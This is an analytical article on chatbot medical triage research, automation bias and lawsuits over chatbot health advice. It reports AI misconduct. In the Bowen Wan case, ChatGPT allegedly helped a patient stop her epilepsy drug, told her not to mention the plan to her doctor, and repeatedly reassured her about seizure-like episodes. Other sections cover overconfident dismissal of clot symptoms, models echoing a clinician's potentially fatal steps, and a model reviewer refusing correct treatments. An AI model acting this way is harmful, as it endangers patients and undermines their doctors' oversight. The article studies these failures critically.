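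Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises classic presentations but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. For example, a man who is still wheezing after using his inhaler four times may be able to speak in full sentences now but be unable to breathe in a few hours. The explanation is plausible, but two conditions are too few to show whether the model is weak on developing illnesses in general or just on asthma.

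The 51.6% miss rate for emergencies also leaves out most of the dangerous illnesses in the study. In 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis, a bleeding stomach and a brief stroke-like attack, the physicians accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health gave one of those answers in 382 of 384 responses, which counts as near-perfect, but it chose the less urgent one 72.7% of the time. If the physicians had labelled all those cases as emergencies, the overall miss rate would have been about 70%, so the result depends heavily on which cases they labelled as emergencies.

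Including test results raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy across all the clear-cut cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly by preventing unneeded appointments. But it missed five of the 16 ketoacidosis emergencies that included blood results, compared with none of the 16 described by symptoms alone. Its explanations described the patient's normal potassium and kidney values as reassuring, although other results in the same list showed ketoacidosis.

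The study found a similar problem with suicide risk. ChatGPT can show a banner that links to a US crisis line, but the banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one vignette, about a man who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, even though normal results do not make a suicidal person safer.

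### Why 16 variants are not 16 cases

Ramaswamy told a reporter that the variations should "produce the exact same result" (Word & Brown, *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*). The variations are therefore useful for testing bias, but each new one adds little information about emergencies in general. For this reason, a peer reviewer of the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues objected that the model was not really being tested 960 times.

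Statisticians measure this loss of information with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number of variants of each vignette, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same vignette. The 16 variants of a vignette count as 16 separate cases if ρ is 0 and as one case if ρ is 1. Across the four emergency vignettes, ChatGPT Health missed 13, 15, 5 and 0 of the 16 variants, which gives a ρ of about 0.62. The 64 responses then carry roughly as much information as six independent ones, so the true miss rate for emergencies of this kind could plausibly be from 20% to 82%. That range is probably too narrow, because the four vignettes describe only two illnesses.

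The repetition is still useful because it shows that the asthma failure was persistent. ChatGPT Health gave the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma case. It was right only in the plainest variant, about a white man with no reassuring friend and no obstacle to care, so a single run of each vignette could have missed the failure.

### The same cases in other formats

Much of the dispute concerns the researchers' prompt. They told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, to pick one letter and to choose even if it would normally ask for more details, which few patients do. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and varied the format. They used only the plainest variant of each vignette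 and ran most formats twice. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

The first format used the original prompt word for word. For the second, the researchers rewrote each case in a patient's own words, had a physician check the new wording, and let the models answer freely. The third used the same rewritten message but allowed only a single letter as the answer. The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes recommended less than immediate emergency care. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and the table gives a range where they disagreed.

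| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free text | Six models, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
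| All four | 51.6% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

All the misses behind the high free-text figure were answers that the judges graded C, "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The judges graded this advice C because the four-letter scale has no level for "today". When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they always chose the emergency department.

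Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the headline rate depends strongly on the output format. They acknowledge that, because the models wrote a new answer in each format, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from different advice and how much from different scoring. The distinction matters because patients read the prose and never see the letter. On this advice, a person with diabetes who tests their ketones straight away would reach the hospital in time, but someone without a meter who reads "be seen today" and waits for an evening appointment might not.

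Free-text answers are also often only the start of a conversation. In 60% of them, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. The experiment ended before the patient could reply. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) describes a test that allows a full exchange. One model plays the triage clinician and asks questions, and another plays the patient and can reveal only facts from a real emergency department record. In this test, the models that were good at drawing out information were not consistently good at judging urgency from it.

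### Why the two replication studies disagree

The paper by Fraile Navarro and colleagues contains two studies with opposite results. In the first, five models were right more often with natural messages (70.1%) than with the exam-style prompt (63.6%). For one asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they could write freely. An earlier version of the paper reported only this study and argued that models perform better in natural conversation. In the second study, which produced the table above, free-text answers to natural messages were right 78.7% of the time across all 60 vignettes, compared with 81.8% for the original prompt. The researchers no longer defend their earlier claim as a general rule.

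The results reversed partly because the cases differed. The first study used 17 new scenarios generated by language models, and its ketoacidosis patient was much more obviously ill, with vomiting, rapid breathing and three days without insulin. The second used the original vignettes and kept every fact the same across formats. The first study also changed the model's background instructions along with the answer format, so either change could have caused the improvement.

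Scoring probably matters most, because someone has to convert a paragraph of conditional advice into one of four levels, while a letter needs no interpretation. In the second study, the same natural messages scored 84.4% when the models answered with a letter and 78.7% when they answered in prose. Forcing a letter therefore added failures in the first study and reduced them in the second, so it is unsafe to treat either format as the true test.

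### What remains of the original finding

ChatGPT Health has not been shown to miss half of all emergencies. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, said that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. That figure comes from only two kinds of emergency, though a reader would naturally assume it covered many, and the tool made no errors on four other kinds.

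A narrower finding still holds, which is that with the original prompt, ChatGPT Health repeatedly told a man with worsening asthma that he could wait a day or two, as did most of the other models when they saw only his symptoms. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that this patient had to go to the emergency department. That objection is reasonable for the symptoms-only version, because the researchers removed the most worrying results but kept the emergency label. It is weaker for the version that reports low oxygen, a raised carbon dioxide level and a peak flow well below the patient's best. With the original prompt, the six other models chose the emergency department in every run of that version, while ChatGPT Health did not in 13 of 16.

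Even with asthma excluded, the January product missed ketoacidosis in five of the 32 responses about that condition (16%). None of the other models made that mistake with the original prompt. This suggests a fault in the January product, which ran on a small model, GPT-5-mini.

The lower rate for the other models may also be too favourable, because it comes from variants without a misleading remark, and real patients often pass on what a friend or relative has said. In a side test on the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department in all eight variants without such a remark but in only one of the eight with one.

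OpenAI has since released a newer free model that it considers better at spotting urgent cases, so the January results are not a reliable measure of the current product.

### Confidence in the missed emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked for a confidence figure from 0% to 100% in their prompt. The article does not include an analysis of these figures, but they provided one when a peer reviewer asked. According to the published review file, average confidence was 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Even that small gap seems to reflect differences in difficulty between vignettes, because among responses to the same vignette, higher confidence did not go with a better chance of being right. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the confidence figure was not informative.

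The study did not report confidence for emergencies separately. ChatGPT Health was right in 48% of its responses to emergencies, so if its confidence in them was close to its average for wrong answers, it was overconfident by almost 30 percentage points.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ChatGPT Health's released answers to 78 vignettes, including the textbook emergencies but not the variants with misleading remarks and other changes. ChatGPT Health was 84.6% accurate on these, and its average confidence was 2.7 points lower, so on average it looks slightly underconfident. But this selection contains one response per vignette and apparently only one missed emergency, so it excludes almost all of the repeated asthma failures. The same paper tested four small open models. The least accurate, DeepSeek-R1 7B, was overconfident by 31 points and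 under-triaged two-thirds of the emergencies.

The clearest evidence about how confident chatbots are when they miss emergencies comes from mental health. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested whether chatbots recognised psychiatric emergencies and had them rate their own confidence. Of the 1,665 available ratings, 95.6% were "high". These included the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, so a safety system that passed only low-confidence answers to a human would have caught none of them.

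A well-calibrated model can still miss patients who need urgent care. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a small model, Laya-421M, that was used to predict whether patients needed immediate care. Its calibration error was only 0.025, lower than that of many larger models on medical exams. It achieved this by answering "no" in 85% of cases, and it missed two-thirds of the patients in the most urgent category, who needed resuscitation.

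### Newer models and other emergencies

Tests from the second half of 2026 include more kinds of emergency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July with 150 questions about breathing and lung disease. A third of the questions described patients who needed emergency care immediately. The models answered in free text, and two respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

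| Result for the 50 high-risk questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Severe under-triage | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Major safety error | 8% | 14% | 22% |

This study avoids two weaknesses of the January test. It has 50 separate high-risk questions instead of four vignettes in many variants, and its five-level scale includes a level for same-day care. Most of the under-triaged answers fell short by only that one level. The severe cases are more worrying because the model suggested care that was delayed further or merely routine. ChatGPT-5.5's measured rate was 8%, but with only 50 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

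All three chatbots did worse on higher-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically acceptable answers to 96% of low-risk questions and 78% of high-risk ones, and Grok 4.1 fell from 88% to 58%. Xiao and colleagues list inappropriate certainty about a diagnosis among the most common major factual errors, though they did not measure confidence. They also gave no credit for disclaimers or expressions of doubt if the advice was unsafe. Repeating a question to ChatGPT-5.5 would seldom have changed its advice, which was clinically consistent in 94% of repeated pairs.

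The results are better for emergencies with distinctive symptoms. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in Chinese on 50 cases involving conditions such as a twisted testicle or a blocked and infected kidney. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, sent all 25 emergencies to hospital in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 93% of emergencies across the runs but missed three of the 25 at least once, so a patient who asks only once could get wrong advice.

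Cai and colleagues point out that always recommending the emergency department would also miss no emergencies, but would send all 25 of the other patients there too. The models almost never sent someone there without need. But choosing the right level of urgency does not make the rest of the advice safe. The reviewing urologists found errors they considered dangerous, such as unsafe instructions for self-treatment, in 3.1% of all responses.

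*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested two models on a larger and more varied set of 453 HealthBench conversations for which most physicians agreed on the urgency. Jev, which outputs probabilities directly, missed 4.3% of the emergencies, and DeepSeek Flash missed 3.6%. In the harmless cases, neither model told patients to seek emergency care at once, but both advised it if certain conditions applied in almost half of the cases.

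Emergency department staff also make triage errors. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million visits in which staff misjudged the urgency of 32.2%, including 3.3% that they rated as less urgent than they were. The 3.3% is a share of all visits, most of which were not life-threatening, so it cannot be compared directly with the share of emergencies that a chatbot misses. Those patients were also already in a hospital, where staff could notice if they got worse, while someone whom a chatbot has told to wait at home may have nobody watching them.

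## How patients and clinicians respond to confident advice

Researchers use randomized experiments to measure how often people act on wrong advice. They give a chatbot to some participants and not others, or give some participants correct advice and others advice with deliberate errors. In these experiments, patients and doctors often accept wrong advice and often ignore correct advice.

### Members of the public

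In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in written scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

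When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these users and named relevant conditions more often. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

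Part of the problem was that users left out facts the model needed, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, so a user picking from them at random would have been right about that often. The conditions users listed were correct 38.7% of the time, which means users could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

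Some participants judged the chatbot's advice by its manner, and one justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A confident manner is a poor guide to whether advice is correct, as one scenario about bleeding around the brain shows. Two users, neither of whom could have known about the other's answer, described the symptoms in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one of them to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

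The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants were also not ill, so they didn't feel the fear or pain that might make someone more or less careful. But a test without human participants would have missed the problem. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

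Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people notice inaccurate advice. They took questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had GPT-3, a much older model, answer them too. Four physicians then sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them:

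| Average rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek further medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the answers labelled "low accuracy" about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. The study did not find that they were more inclined to see a doctor after a low-accuracy answer than after an accurate one. An answer could get the label if three of the four physicians replied "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so not every answer in that group was wrong or dangerous.

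Readers may not see signs of a model's reliability that are available in its internal probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people models' answers to general-knowledge questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. A long, detailed answer about chest pain may therefore reassure a patient more than a short one that is equally likely to be wrong.

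### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of this bias in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

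Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by an average of about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to view the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

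Experience reduces clinicians' bias toward accepting wrong AI suggestions but does not remove it. The clearest evidence comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which did not use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes this bias worse, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

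Some of this effect may have little to do with whether the advice comes from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whether or not it had that label. A colleague can also mislead a doctor, but a single model may advise hundreds of thousands of doctors at once.

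A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this by running an AI assistant in every consultation but showing the doctor its suggestions in only some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Most of the agreement therefore probably came from difficult cases that both the doctor and the assistant got wrong. The remaining 17 points may be automation bias, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

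Overall, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the same assistant and 62.3% without it. But they had no reference books or search engine in either condition, so the assistant would probably help less in normal practice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which access to GPT-4 barely helped doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, so doctors with access to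 it mostly did not benefit from answers that were better than their own.

More recent trials have found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

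Wu and colleagues examined why in a randomized study using the NOHARM cases. In April 2026, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. They used conventional resources without AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for two, in an order that varied between physicians. The researchers scored the 606 plans with the marking scheme they had used for the AI systems.

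Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but the physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians messaged the GPT-5.4 assistant, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. In the transcripts, the assistant often made appropriate recommendations that the physician then left out of the plan. Adding all of the assistant's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or the assistant achieved, so the physicians must have contributed useful actions that the assistant missed.

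The combined score was calculated afterwards, and no physician worked that way. The marking scheme also rewards completeness, and a busy doctor may have good reasons for a shorter plan. The study contained no planted errors, so it provides better evidence about physicians neglecting good advice than about them accepting bad advice.

The same doctor can rely on a model both too much and too little. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and a doctor accepts 70% of them without being able to tell which are which. The doctor accepts seven wrong recommendations and rejects 27 right ones. If training persuades the doctor to trust the model more and accept 90%, the doctor rejects only nine right recommendations but accepts nine wrong ones. Urging more caution has the opposite effect. Both kinds of error fall only if the doctor gets better at telling right recommendations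 from wrong ones. A doctor who accepted 90% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones would reject nine right recommendations and accept three wrong ones.

### When the user's mistake changes the model's answer

Users can also influence the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested this with 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. When an expert clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was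 almost unaffected.

The mistaken clinician also proposed harmful next steps, and the models often repeated them. Physicians had judged that some of these steps could be fatal. On average, a model repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, but only 5.3% in more than half. The published percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, so these rates are rough. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

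A model that resists bad arguments may resist good ones too. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on did so only 6% to 7% of the time. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it switched to it in only about 27% of cases. GPT-4o's agreement and GPT-5's disagreement are therefore both weak evidence of whether a doctor is right.

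This kind of repetition is dangerous because it looks like confirmation. A doctor who mentions a suspected harmless cause to the model, then reads it back in a fluent analysis, may feel surer without having had a second opinion. Patients can prompt the same repetition by asking leading questions. In the study by Bean and colleagues, several users asked mainly closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the replies. Remarks from friends who played down symptoms had a similar effect on ChatGPT Health in borderline cases.

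In the study of clinician input, when researchers told the models that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to the mistaken input, and all three models tested kept the benefit of expert input. However, this did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most harmful steps. A doctor can avoid much of the problem by asking for the model's view before giving their own.

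Models are also unreliable as a check on a senior doctor's decisions. *ClinAuth* simulated a hospital in which a model reviewed an attending physician's proposed treatments and controlled access to the patient's record. Over 20,000 simulations, the models let fatal errors through in 37.3% of the harmful cases and refused correct treatment in 17.1% of the harmless ones.

### Whether showing uncertainty helps

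One way to help people tell good advice from bad is to show them how sure the model is. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by varying the phrase that began each answer. People were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began with "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's token probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

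However, participants' own answers did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right only 33% of the time, because they knew too little to find a better answer. Doubt is useful only to people who have an alternative, and patients can see a doctor, so an honest expression of doubt could be more useful in medicine than in a quiz.

Expressions of uncertainty probably have to be blunt. Tentative phrasing and disclaimers had at most a modest effect in the earlier experiment on chatbot medical advice. Steyvers and colleagues put an explicit statement of doubt at the start of the answer, which is harder to overlook than a "may" or "could" later on.

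Accuracy figures and colour-coded ratings of AI advice have helped doctors in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

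The trial cannot show which part of the display helped, since everyone in that group saw all of it. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because different models often make the same natural mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake would make matters worse. Explanations are not a dependable substitute for a confidence signal either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

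Another difficulty is that a model would have to express doubt often. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its correct ones. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, 750 of them right, and adds warnings to doubtful answers instead of withholding them. To cut the error rate among the unmarked answers to 5%, it would have to mark about 605 answers, about 375 of which would be right. Someone who checked every marked answer would find nothing wrong more than 60% of the time.

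People may well learn to ignore such warnings, as doctors do with alerts about drug interactions. The evidence on chatbots is inconclusive. Steyvers and colleagues gave each person 40 questions and Qazi and colleagues gave each doctor six cases, too few to show what happens after months of daily use. A model with better discrimination could give fewer warnings, and each would deserve more attention.

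### Whether a human reviewer is enough

Developers rely on clinicians to review a model's output (a "human in the loop"), and the law requires human oversight of some AI systems. In the trials, reviewers caught some errors and missed many. When shown wrong suggestions, the Spanish family doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis first more than half of the time, and even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. If a reviewer catches half of a model's dangerous errors, the risk falls by half, but the remaining errors still reach patients.

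These figures may not carry over to a working hospital. The planted errors were far more frequent than a good model's errors would be, which gave the doctors more chances to become suspicious. Rare errors may be harder to catch, and Wu and colleagues warn that more accurate systems can increase automation bias for this reason. But doctors with real patients can examine them, order tests and see them again the next day, and they are responsible for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

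One trial with real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined a chatbot that collected information from patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from the notes of doctors who had not, so the doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. But the analysis looked for a general change in the notes, and it would not have detected a doctor who accepted one dangerous error in several hundred cases.

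Doctors review a model's output best when they have something to compare it with. Doctors who read the model's plan first may never think of the test it left out, and if they tell the model their own theory first, it may repeat that theory. It would probably be safer for doctors to reach a conclusion separately from the model and then compare the two, so that a disagreement prompts a second look. That takes time, and it cannot protect a patient who consults a chatbot alone at home.

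## Deaths and injuries blamed on chatbot advice

The best-documented cases of harm involve people who consulted ChatGPT alone, often for months. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits against OpenAI, and a complaint gives only the plaintiff's account. The claim that the advice caused the harm remains unproven in every suit described here.

### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had epilepsy from the age of 14. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October 2026. New York Times reporters went through more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT, according to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026). In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, according to *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (The Straits Times, 2026).

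Wan took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. After Amazon told her in November 2025 that it was eliminating her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports her parents' allegation that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave her a plan to cut her dose to zero in about 25 days, starting on 16 January 2026. They also allege that before a doctor's appointment on 29 January, ChatGPT advised her not to mention the plan, and that it praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level.

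Wan soon described confusion, gaps in time and episodes that resembled her earlier seizures. ChatGPT said her brain was adjusting, and at one point told her she had absolutely no reason to worry. The Times counted at least 158 occasions when she expressed concern. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not. On 11 February she asked about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT replied that it was not dangerous. She died on or about the following day.

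The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), which means that a person with epilepsy died suddenly and the examination found no other cause. SUDEP often follows a seizure, but the diagnosis does not require evidence of one, so news reports that she died of a seizure go further than the official finding. Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. Drug levels can change after death, but a result that low is consistent with her having almost stopped taking the drug. It does not prove that stopping killed her, because people with severe epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine. Her epilepsy was severe, and *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she had near-daily seizures from around 2021.

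*אל תספרי לרופא* (גואטה, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports the suit's claim that the 25-day plan contradicted the drug's approved instructions. But the US label quoted by EconoTimes calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, so the original plan was long enough by that standard, though the parents also allege that ChatGPT later sped it up. The label describes how to stop the drug, but a patient's doctor still has to decide whether stopping is wise. Wan's epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, told the Times that it would have been malpractice for him to take away a medicine that was clearly working. ChatGPT's more serious errors were therefore helping her stop without a doctor and interpreting possible seizures as progress.

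One widely repeated quotation probably concerns a different drug, which appears from Harrison Dupré's account to be an antidepressant. Wan asked whether she could cut her pills without telling her doctor, and ChatGPT answered "yes, you can absolutely do that". It called this a very common kind of "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the Times they had never heard. The exchange still shows ChatGPT confidently inventing a medical custom, although Wan wrote in Chinese and the English wording is a translation.

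Sycophancy probably explains the plan and the praise, because Wan wanted to stop the drug and the chatbot helped her do it. The chatbot's reassurance that there was "absolutely no reason to worry" about her symptoms was also badly overconfident, because a seizure is one of the most likely explanations when someone with epilepsy cuts her medication and has episodes that resemble her seizures. The two explanations overlap, since sycophancy can cause overconfidence.

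The length of the conversation may also have mattered. Putting her questions to the same model in a new chat, without her history, would help test this. If the model then advised calling a doctor, the long conversation was probably at fault, and if it still reassured her, it was overconfident from the start. Outsiders can no longer easily run that test because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. In any case, the model could draw on its earlier replies, so its answers to her 158 worries were not independent of each other.

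OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. That version was still available on the day she died. The company also says that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations.

### Scott Winters

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, survived a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lung's arteries) and sued OpenAI over it a year later, on 22 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes many of GPT-4o's replies, but his lawyers chose the quotations.

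Winters had been unwell since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later a worse one forced him to stop mid-sermon. An emergency crew examined him and told him he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It drew up a recovery plan that kept him mostly in a recliner, and told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". According to the complaint, it also suggested that the condition would count as serious only after at least eight to ten more episodes.

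Hours before the embolism, Winters mentioned a tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT replied that it was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic trouble, and "not something dangerous". Pain there can be a sign of a clot in a leg vein, which can break off and travel to the lungs, and weeks of sitting still make such clots more likely. The doubt implied by "very likely" should have been enough to change the advice. If the phrase means 90%, there was a 10% chance that something else was wrong. If only a quarter of that 10% was a clot, the risk was 2.5%. Testing for a clot in the lung is worthwhile at a risk of about 2%, so he needed a doctor.

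Winters's hospital doctors doubted the chatbot's diagnosis. One wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)", and another considered it "less likely". They attributed the embolism to his lack of movement, but also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. The difference matters for the lawsuit. If immobility caused the first clots, the advice to stay in the recliner may have helped cause the illness. If clots were already causing his dizziness in early June, the illness began before that advice, and the chatbot did harm mainly by delaying a diagnosis that the emergency crew also missed. He was also too dizzy to walk far, so he would have spent much of the time sitting down whatever ChatGPT told him.

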